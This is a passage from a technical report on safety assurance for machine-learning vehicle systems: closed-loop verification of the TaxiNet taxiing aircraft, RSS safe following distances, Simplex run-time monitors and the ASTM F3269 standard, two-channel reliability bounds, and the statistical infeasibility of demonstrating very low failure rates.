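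The network may be accurate only while the aircraft is near the line, and the aircraft stays there only if the network is accurate. The argument avoids circularity by proceeding one picture at a time. The aircraft starts near the line, so the first estimate is good and keeps it near the line until the second picture, and so on. This works only if the contract holds in every state that the aircraft can reach under it.

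A contract can allow more error in some situations than in others. When the aircraft is 1.5 metres right of the line and parallel to it, an estimate of 2.5 metres right only makes it turn back more sharply. An estimate that places it left of the line makes it steer away from the line, as in the shadow scenario. A contract that permits more error in the harmless direction is easier for the network to meet.

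Engineers can also use contracts to find a safe ODD. They start with a wide range of conditions, compute the contract that the network satisfies there, and narrow the range until the contract is strong enough for a safety proof. According to Mitra and colleagues, researchers have used this method to find safe ranges of ambient light and sun angle for automated landing.

The correctness part can be proved, but for camera images the conformance part usually depends on a comparison with collected data, so the combined result is only as reliable as that data.

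### Replacing the camera and network by a table

Where no strict contract holds, a model of how often the network errs may be more useful. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built one for a 24-layer version of TaxiNet. They divided the sideways position into five bands within 8 metres of the line and the heading into three directions. Then they ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its answers. For the heading, the frequencies were:

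| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These frequencies replace the camera and the network in a Markov chain, a model that moves between a limited number of states with fixed probabilities. In each round, the model draws an estimate from the table, looks up the controller's command and moves the aircraft. The model checker PRISM computed the probability that the aircraft goes more than 8 metres off the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. This took less than a tenth of a second, because the size of the model does not depend on the size of the network.

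In one path to failure, the aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. Errors in the estimates lead to a right turn with a probability of 26.6%, which puts the aircraft to the right of the line and pointing right. The controller then goes straight on with a probability of 19.9%, and the aircraft reaches the outermost band. If the controller goes straight on again, with a probability of 17.2%, the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The probability of the whole path is the product of these three, 0.9%, and the matching path on the left adds almost nothing. Over 29 steering decisions, the published model gives a probability of about 21% that the aircraft leaves the taxiway and about 25% that it first turns too far.

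These figures may be far from the real aircraft's failure rate. The model overstates the risk by letting a single wrong turn move the aircraft into the next band, although the bands are several metres wide. It also treats errors in different pictures as independent, which understates the risk because a shadow stays in view for many pictures. If the same shadow caused all three wrong commands in the path above, the probability could be as high as 17% instead of 0.9%.

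The rates of rare errors are also hard to estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues write that the network does not mistake left for right, but their table of positions contains eight such mistakes among about 7,000 off-centre images. None of the 398 images in the far-left band produced this mistake, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%. They also computed confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, but these calculations became too slow after three steering decisions, and the reported intervals leave out transitions that did not appear in the data.

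A worst-case abstraction ignores how often the network returns each estimate and allows it to return any of them. The model checker then determines whether a failure is possible at all. For TaxiNet it is, but that result alone is of little use. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that then computes the weakest assumption about the network under which the system would be safe. In the taxiing model, for example, the network must not report "on the line, pointing left" when the aircraft is pointing right, because the controller would turn it further right. Testers can check such conditions on labelled images and use them to identify which errors matter for safety.

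### The safe distance between two cars

Some safety theorems leave out perception. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from Mobileye, proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules with proofs. A car that follows the rules should never cause an accident, although a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop others from hitting it.

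The simplest rule concerns the distance to the car in front. The rear car drives at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The front car may suddenly brake at up to b_f. The rear car needs a response time ρ, during which it may still accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b_r or harder. The smallest safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f),

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it stops, and the last gives the front car's stopping distance. If both cars drive at 20 m/s, the response takes 0.5 s, a is 2 m/s², b_r is 4 m/s² and b_f is 8 m/s², then

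d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres.

The proof first shows that it is enough to compare where the cars stop. The front car brakes harder, so once both have the same speed, the gap only shrinks until they stop. The rest of the proof uses induction over time. The rear car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the gap falls below the safe distance d, the rear car responds as the rule requires, and no collision can happen before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The same reasoning then applies to the next dangerous moment.

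If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², its stopping distance falls from 25 to 20 metres, and the safe distance rises to about 45.4 metres. The proof is equally valid for both braking values. But a car that keeps the distance calculated for the lower value will hit a front car with the stronger brakes at about 6 m/s, or 23 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not hold in this case. Assuming unlimited braking would be safer, but it would require a gap of 65.4 metres, as if every car ahead were standing still, and make normal traffic impossible. The researchers therefore want regulators to set the values.

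Assumptions about delay and measurement also matter. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) adds delays to the model and finds that two cars may then put the start of a dangerous situation at different times, and that start time determines who was responsible. The rule also relies on a measured distance. If a camera can overestimate the gap by up to 3 metres, the car has to keep 43.4 metres instead of 40.4, and someone has to establish that 3-metre error bound.

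### Does the theorem apply to the real world?

All these theorems concern a model, not a real aircraft with a camera and tyres on wet pavement. As with any proof in a safety case, a separate argument has to connect the model to the aircraft. How serious this limitation is depends on how well people can test the model.

Engineers can validate a model by comparing it with observations. This is routine for the equations of motion, because they can drive the aircraft and measure its path, but it is much harder for generated images. Akinwande and colleagues compared theirs only with simulated pictures, and they state that no formal guarantee connects their model to a real camera. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) goes further on the software side. It verifies the braking rules for traffic in one direction with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous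 motion, and translates the model into program code in a way that preserves the proof. Monitors derived from the model then measure how well the model agrees with a simulation. But the simulation is also a model, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator accurate for one driving policy may be wrong for the next, for example because the new policy confuses human drivers in a way nobody has modelled.

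Confidence intervals deal with a narrower problem, the limited amount of data. In the outermost band on the right, TaxiNet placed the aircraft on the line in 151 of 629 images, or 24%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 27%. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) puts such intervals into the model and has a model checker assume the worst value in each. The result is a minimum probability that a run is safe, which holds with a stated confidence in the data.

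An interval estimated from sunny images is wrong for rain, however narrow it is. Peper and colleagues therefore collect new data where the system will operate and compute the probability that the error rates there lie within the old intervals. This answers the objection better than more data from the old place would. Their way of combining the results is less convincing for safety. They compute a confidence for each state of the system and recommend reporting the median, because states with few observations would otherwise dominate. Up to half of the states can then have a lower confidence than the reported figure, and the dangerous states near the edge of a taxiway are likely to have few observations. Their formal guarantee for a new environment uses the more cautious choice, the lowest confidence of any state.

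The remaining reply is to check the assumptions while the system operates. An onboard computer can monitor speed and daylight, but it cannot directly check whether a position estimate is within 0.5 metres of the truth because, as Mitra and colleagues note, the system has no access to the true position. Some researchers restrict the generated assumptions to sequences of estimates, which a monitor can observe, while others add independent sensors.

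A theorem about a model can still make the remaining question much easier to answer. For the two cars, it reduces the question of whether a distance is safe to a few quantities that test drivers can measure on a track, such as how hard the car in front can brake. For the taxiing aircraft, it reduces the question to whether the network's estimates stay within their tolerances throughout the ODD. With the error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues measured, TaxiNet falls far short of that requirement.

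## Monitors and fallbacks that limit a network's failures

TaxiNet's estimates are often wrong, so the aircraft needs a safeguard that takes over before a wrong estimate leads it off the pavement. In the safety case for the taxiing aircraft, G6 is the undeveloped claim that a monitor stops the aircraft before it is 2 metres off the centreline. Engineers call this general approach run-time assurance.

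The untrusted controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). The system's designers only had to calculate when the aircraft must pull up, without predicting why a pilot might fail.

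### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. An advanced controller, which may contain a network, normally runs the system, and a simple, verified controller serves as a fallback. In every control cycle, a decision module chooses between them. According to Crenshaw (2008), this design keeps the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the advanced one.

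The decision module has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent a violation. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer stop. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy all safety limits, from recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system within those limits. A common method shrinks the recoverable set by the furthest the system can move in one cycle, and switches to the fallback when the system leaves this smaller set.

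For the taxiing aircraft, suppose the fallback straightens the wheels and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, after a delay of half a second. From 5 metres per second, the aircraft needs 2.5 + 6.25 = 8.75 metres to stop. If it is p metres from the line and points away from it at an angle θ, it stops within the limit when

p + 8.75 sin θ ≤ 2.

At a heading of 5 degrees, the monitor must act by the time the offset reaches 1.24 metres. But the network keeps steering during the half-second delay. If it can turn the wheels up to 5 degrees the wrong way, the heading can grow by 2.5 degrees and the limit falls to 0.9 metres. If the monitor's position measurement can also be wrong by 0.3 metres, the limit falls to 0.6 metres.

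Engineers then have to establish three things:

- The fallback keeps the aircraft safe from every recoverable state.
- The decision module always switches in time, given the worst delays and measurement errors.
- Both programs run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating-system fault that crashes either one breaks the guarantee.

Engineers who rely on a monitor and fallback for safety no longer have to prove anything about the network. Hobbs and colleagues note that verifying the monitor and fallback gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when that controller changes.

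The architecture also needs a rule for handing control back. Rapid switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable alone, so *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires a minimum "dwell time" between switches. A gentler alternative to switching is a filter that changes each unsafe command only as much as necessary to make it safe, for example by reducing a steering angle from 5 degrees to 2.

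The recoverable set is easy to calculate for an aircraft that only has to brake, but much harder for more complicated systems. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still names this difficulty as the constraint on safe switching. If engineers use a smaller set to be cautious, the fallback interrupts the network more often than necessary.

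### The ASTM standard

For aircraft, the main reference is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards organisation ASTM. The standard is mainly for unmanned aircraft. It calls the untrusted part a "complex function" and surrounds it with four trusted components.

| Component | Task | Example for the taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
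| Input manager | Checks that data are valid and consistent | Rejects a GPS position that jumps 50 metres in a second |
| Safety monitor | Decides when to switch | Calculates where the aircraft would stop |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source | Connects either the normal controller or the fallback |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system in a safe state | Straightens the wheels and brakes |

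The designer sets bounds that the system must never cross, such as 2 metres from the line, and a tighter threshold that triggers the recovery function. Crossing the bounds counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The designer must quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the completed recovery.

The designer must also calculate the coverage, meaning the operating conditions in which the protection works, and ensure that nobody uses the system outside them. In ASTM's formula, a condition is covered if at least one monitor and at least one recovery function work there. This formula can overstate the protection. Suppose a GPS monitor detects drift by day and night, while a camera monitor detects obstacles only by day. Night then counts as covered if any recovery function works at night, although nothing detects obstacles then. A designer should calculate coverage separately for each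 hazard.

Some important points are only recommended, including keeping the false-alarm rate acceptable, preventing rapid switching, and not using run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function. Run-time assurance appeals to developers mainly because it could let them improve a network after certification with few changes to the approval. Cofer describes the goal as getting the FAA to agree that such improvements don't require recertifying the vehicle.

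### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can examine the network's inputs as well as the aircraft's position. An out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm when an input differs too much from the training data. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses conformal anomaly detection, which for camera images could work as follows:

1. Engineers choose a score for how strange a picture is. One option is to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and rebuilds them, on ordinary pictures. It rebuilds unfamiliar pictures badly, so the error can serve as the score.
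2. They calculate the scores of, say, 999 other ordinary pictures.
3. In operation, the detector counts how many of these pictures are at least as strange as the new one. If the count is k, it calculates (k + 1)/1000.
4. It raises an alarm if the result is 0.01 or less, which means that k is at most 9.

If the new picture comes from the same conditions as the 999, the chance of an alarm is at most 1%. At one picture a second, that could still produce 36 false alarms an hour, so a practical detector has to combine evidence from several pictures. Koutsoukos applies the approach to time series and evaluates detectors on airport images, driving data and an underwater vehicle.

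The 1% guarantee limits false alarms but not missed detections. Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign of danger, because an unfamiliar picture may be harmless and the network may misread a familiar one. The version of TaxiNet that Păsăreanu and colleagues measured often read straight headings as left. If those pictures resemble the training data, the detector is unlikely to flag them.

Checking the network's outputs catches some of these errors. In the shadow scenario, the estimate moves from 1.5 metres right of the line to 1 metre left. To cover that distance in one second, the aircraft would have to be heading 30 degrees off the line, so a monitor that gets the heading from another sensor can reject the estimate. The same monitor would accept a steady error of 2 metres, because the estimate doesn't jump. Păsăreanu (2024), in *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled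 Autonomous Systems*, derives the conditions for such checks from closed-loop proofs.

### Trials on the taxiing aircraft and other vehicles

Cofer's demonstration on Boeing's taxiing system in 2020 used three monitors to estimate the cross-track error without the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up movements from the GPS velocity signal. It is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and can reset the GPS position.
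- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations when neither of the others is available, starting from their best estimate.

A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt, depending on its current and predicted position. The team generated both programs, along with proofs of their correctness, from formal specifications. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, so that the aircraft can recover from a temporary slowdown or halt.

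The slow command avoids many unnecessary stops. Suppose a perfectly controlled aircraft starts on the line with a heading of 8 degrees. After one second it is 0.70 metres off the line, and with the braking figures above it would stop 1.91 metres off the line. Allowing for one wrong steering command raises this to 2.24 metres, so the monitor would have to stop the aircraft even though its controller had made no error. From the same position and heading at half the speed, the aircraft would stop about 1.1 metres off the line.

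To test the monitors, the team deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at 4 pm, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The mechanism can therefore work, but Cofer gives no failure rates, and these runs don't establish how often it would miss an unplanned failure.

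Other teams have tested run-time assurance on real vehicles, or plan to. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes tests in which drones stood in for spacecraft, with controllers that had learned by trial and error. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of unmanned aircraft for use over cities. The assurance software runs independently of the untrusted autopilot, assesses risk during the flight, and can start a contingency manoeuvre automatically or through a pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* describes a planned test of a network that flies in formation with a crewed aircraft. A safety pilot on board will be able to take control at any time, a sensible precaution that also means the test will not depend on the monitor alone.

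### The two-channel theorem

A certifier also needs to know how often the network and the monitor will fail together. Multiplying their separate failure probabilities understates this, because failures cluster in difficult situations. Suppose 10% of situations are difficult, and each system fails in 1% of those and never otherwise. Each then fails in one situation out of 1,000, and multiplying the two probabilities gives one in a million. But even if they fail independently within the difficult situations, both fail in 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ of all situations, which is ten times as often.

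Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid this problem by asking a different question about the simpler system. They consider a complex channel A and a simple channel B, either of which can make the system safe. Channel B is perfect if it never has a critical failure, whatever happens. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, meaning an occasion when the system has to act, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. Then

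P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

The inequality holds because a perfect B never fails. It is cautious because it treats an imperfect B as failing whenever A does. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether B is imperfect does not depend on how difficult the situation is. Once p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A fails on a given demand.

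The idea came from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Its main channel has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands. Its second channel is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults at all. For a monitored aircraft function, the main channel's failure rate per hour replaces p_A.

The theorem makes a proof about a simple monitor valuable, because a proof covers every case and so directly supports a claim that the monitor is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible. The probability is above zero because the specification may be wrong or the proof tool may have a bug. With a network that fails hazardously 10⁻³ times an hour, a monitor with a 10⁻³ chance of being imperfect would limit undetected failures to 10⁻⁶ an hour. Because the whole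 system fails ten times as often if the network does, Hobbs and colleagues have good reason to want some confidence in the main controller as well.

A single failure of the simple channel in the final tests also defeats the claim of perfection. Littlewood and Rushby then require the developer to replace the whole channel.

### Failures with a shared cause

The theorem does not cover causes that disable the network and the monitor together. For monitored systems, Littlewood and Rushby add a term for shared mechanisms such as sensors:

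undetected failure rate ≤ M + F × P,

where M is the failure rate due to shared mechanisms, F is the main channel's rate of other failures, and P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect.

The shared term can easily dominate. Suppose the network fails hazardously 10⁻³ times an hour and the monitor misses 1% of these failures, so the undetected rate is 10⁻⁵. Now suppose that 5% of the network's failures also blind the monitor, perhaps because both use a camera facing a low sun. The rate becomes

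10⁻³ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵.

| Network failures that blind the monitor | Other failures that the monitor misses | Undetected failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 1% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 0.1% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | None | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5% | 1% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

If 5% of the network's failures are shared with the monitor, making the monitor catch all the others reduces the rate only from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Cutting the shared failures to 0.5% instead reduces it to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, so a separate sensor would help more than further verification of the monitor. To reach 10⁻⁹ per hour, the usual figure for catastrophic failures in aviation, the monitor could miss no more than one in a million of this network's failures for any reason.

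Monitors can share causes of failure that are hard to see. Cofer's GPS monitor appears independent of the camera, but the vision monitor can reset its position estimate. If the edge detector mistakes the border of a shadow for the centreline, the error may pass to the GPS monitor, and also to the inertial monitor when it starts from the vision and GPS monitors' estimate.

Proving the monitor's calculation correct does not remove this weakness, because the proof does not show that p is the aircraft's true position. Littlewood and Rushby similarly hold that perfection is the wrong concept for the match between a measured quantity and the real event, since the match is better in some situations than in others. They expect good design to make the shared term small. That is plausible for an aircraft with GPS and inertial sensors, but less so for an indoor robot with only cameras.

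### False alarms

A monitor can also cause an accident by intervening when the system it monitors is working correctly. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a series of stalls. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft was in fact rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main instrument displays. The monitor met its specification, so proving its code correct would not have prevented the incident.

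Suppressing alarms creates the opposite danger. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel pumps could not deliver its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer discarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They recommend monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would reveal the problem much earlier and probably cause few false alarms.

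How much a developer has to prove about false alarms depends on what the alarm does. If it only makes pilots work through a checklist, Littlewood and Rushby accept a modest claim. If it triggers something dangerous, they say the monitor might need a probability of imperfection of, for example, 10⁻⁶, unless tests also show that false alarms would be rare.

### When stopping is not safe

Halting is a good fallback on a quiet taxiway but a bad one on a runway where another aircraft is about to land. Cofer's requirements include avoiding unnecessary stops on the runway. An aeroplane in flight cannot stop. When stopping is unsafe or impossible, something else has to take over the lost function.

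ASTM allows a human to act as the recovery function, but a pilot may not have enough time to correct the taxiing aircraft. At 5 metres per second and 8 degrees to the line, the aircraft is 2 metres off the line after 2.9 seconds, so a pilot who needs five seconds to look up and understand the situation is too late. An automatic fallback that can continue the journey avoids this delay, but it may need almost the same abilities as the network and be almost as hard to verify.

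*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that checks the fallback's plans during operation instead of proving the fallback safe in advance. The fallback can therefore be a neural network too. Before the main controller's next command takes effect, the decision module checks that a safe sequence of fallback commands would still exist after it. If the check fails, the system carries out the last sequence that passed. In a case study with groups of F-16s, this method provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

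The proof now depends on the checking program and its model of aircraft motion. The aircraft also needs a safe plan before the main controller takes over, and each plan has to end in a state that the aircraft can maintain. For an aeroplane, that might be circling clear of other traffic, which is safe only until the fuel runs low.

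## Statistical evidence and very low failure rates

The fifth premise of the safety argument is that any failures getting past the proofs, the monitor and the fallback are rare enough. Developers can check this by operating the system and counting failures, but confirming a very low failure rate this way would take impractically long.

### Testing without failures

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn = ln 20 ≈ 3. After n failure-free hours, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, meaning that a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that the rate is below 3/n is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the developer knew before the test.

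| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours | One aircraft | 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

The last row, aviation's figure for catastrophic failures, is a reasonable requirement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that if one critical system on each aircraft failed at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

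NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, the first failure would take 114 years on average, even with 10,000 copies on test.

They also examined whether developers could extrapolate from a falling failure rate. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less.

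Simulation can shorten the test. A thousand computers, each simulating taxiing a thousand times faster than real time, would complete three billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that faster computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but add that the limit is then whether the simulator and the program that judges its results are trustworthy. For example, a simulator that does not draw the aircraft's shadow provides no evidence about the shadow's effect on the system, however many hours it runs.

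Without any prior knowledge, past success says little about the distant future. Littlewood and Strigini derive a simple formula for an observer who starts in complete ignorance. After t₀ failure-free hours, the probability of another t failure-free hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 99% chance of completing the next ten, but only a 50% chance of completing another 1,000.

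### How many miles must a car drive?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this.

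Estimating the fatality rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' fatality rate.

Less serious events are much easier to study. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the failure-free test needs only about 3.9 million miles. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, with 11 crashes, two with injuries and none fatal. A comparison that Kalra and Paddock cite found that the fleet might have fewer crashes with only property damage than human drivers, but had driven too little to compare injuries or deaths.

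*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven more than 20 million miles by 2020. Even if no one had died, 20 million miles would rule out only rates above 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the limit would be 3 deaths per 100 million miles, still almost three times the human rate. An operator can therefore have good evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do long before it has good evidence about deaths.

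In a 2025 mailing-list discussion, Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, objected to the calculation, asking why the fleet should have only 100 cars. He proposed 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, which would cover 275 million miles in about five months. In his reply in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini (2025) distinguishes the question of whether cars already in mass use have proved safe from the question of whether to allow their mass use in the first place. Data from Jones's fleet could answer the first question, but a regulator who has to decide before mass use can't wait for those data. If those cars were only as safe as human drivers, about three people would die during the 275 million miles.

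### Starting from a justified belief

A developer who has analysed hazards, proved properties and built a monitor knows something about the system before testing it. Suppose this work justifies a confidence of 1 − x that the system's failure probability is at most y per demand. The worst case consistent with this belief is that the system fails with probability exactly y if the belief is true and fails every time if it is false. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

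(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

To claim a failure probability of 10⁻³, the developer could, for example, establish 99.95% confidence in a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴, since 0.0005 + 0.0005 − 0.00000025 is just under 0.001. The claimed probability cannot be lower than the remaining doubt, so somebody who is 99% sure that a monitor is perfect cannot claim a failure probability below 1% on that basis alone. A claim of 10⁻⁹ would require a doubt of less than one in a billion, which no hazard study or proof can justify.

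Conservative Bayesian inference combines a stated belief about a system's failure rate with test results. It considers every probability distribution of the failure rate that is consistent with the belief, updates each with the results, and gives the least favourable answer. Even a short test without failures greatly improves on the answer from the belief alone, because a system that always fails would fail on the first demand. An ordinary Bayesian analysis instead requires one complete distribution, and Zhao and colleagues warn that choosing one for convenience can add unjustified assumptions.

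95% confidence in a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴ alone supports only a claim of about 5 × 10⁻². After 100 failure-free demands, the expected failure probability falls to about 7 × 10⁻⁴, according to a formula from Zhao and colleagues. Rushby (2016), in *Assurance Cases and their Evidence Arguments*, similarly argues that confidence in the absence of faults, combined with a modest amount of failure-free operation, can give credible assurance for critical systems.

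The method helps less when the claimed failure rate is very low. If assessors start with 95% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, they still need about 38 million failure-free demands to support a claim of 10⁻⁹. If each demand is an hour of operation, that takes more than 4,000 years.

Zhao and colleagues apply the approach to the road example. Suppose a company aims to be 100 times safer than human drivers and is 90% confident that it has succeeded. It wants 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe as humans. The worst case has only two possibilities: the cars exactly meet the company's goal, or they are very slightly worse than human drivers. The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, an increase by a factor of 2.11. Every fatality-free mile multiplies the odds by e^(1.08 × 10⁻⁸), so the company needs

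ln 2.11 / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles,

a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the company is only 10% confident at the start, the odds have to rise from 1 to 9 to 19 to 1, and it needs 476 million miles.

If one death occurs, the company that started with 90% confidence would need far more miles, about 1.6 billion by the same theorem. The calculation assumes that hardware failures, such as a burst tyre, prevent any car from being safer than one death in 10¹⁵ miles. In the worst case, cars that meet the goal are this safe, so a death is strong evidence that the company's cars do not meet it.

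The result also depends on the source of the 90% figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that went through similar proofs and asking what fraction turned out to be free of safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects such figures, not even how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. If the only evidence is a development method's record of n successes in n projects, and the observer starts in ignorance, they put the probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight systems that achieved the required failure rate, and confirming even one of them could take decades of operation. A proof about a simple monitor deserves considerable weight in this calculation, but experts currently have to judge how much.

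### What counts as a failure in the records

Test records also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a monitor in a car that decides whether to intervene. The monitor makes 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records only "four failures", the assessor does not know how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use such coarse data cautiously.

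It can also be difficult to tell which decisions were wrong. If the monitor stops the taxiing aircraft and nothing bad happens, the stop may have prevented an accident or been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the stop, usually in a simulation, and the result depends on the simulator.

### Combining proofs with an operational profile

An operational profile gives the proportion of each kind of situation in actual use. It allows engineers to combine robustness proofs, which each cover images close to a sample, with tests of the remaining images:

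1. Divide the operating conditions into groups and estimate each group's share of the pictures.
2. Measure what fraction of each group the proofs cover.
3. Test randomly chosen pictures from the uncovered part of each group, and calculate an upper bound on the failure probability there.
4. Multiply each bound by the uncovered fraction and the group's share, and add up the results.

The numbers in this taxiing aircraft example are illustrative. Each of the three test bounds holds with 98.3% confidence, so all three hold together with at least 95% confidence. At 98.3% confidence, each bound is about 4.1/n, instead of the 3/n used for 95%.

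| Condition | Share at airport A | Share at airport B | Covered by proofs | Failure-free tests of the rest | Bound for the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast | 70% | 40% | 90% | 4,100 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, no shadow in view | 28% | 40% | 80% | 4,100 | 0.0002 |
| Clear, shadow in view | 2% | 20% | None | 410 | 0.01 |

For airport A, the bound on the failure probability per picture is

0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.28 × 0.0002 + 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00033.

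The shadow accounts for more than half of the total, although it appears in only 2% of the pictures. Testing ten times as many shadow pictures without a failure would more than halve the total, while further proofs for overcast weather would hardly change it.

The number of tests needed is proportional to the share of pictures that proofs leave uncovered. If proofs cover 90% of the pictures in a group, the developer needs a tenth as many tests for the same bound. To reduce the number of tests by a factor of 1,000, proofs would have to cover 99.9%. Treating covered pictures as free of failures also requires assuming that a picture close to a sample in its pixels was taken from nearly the same position, which a robustness proof does not establish.

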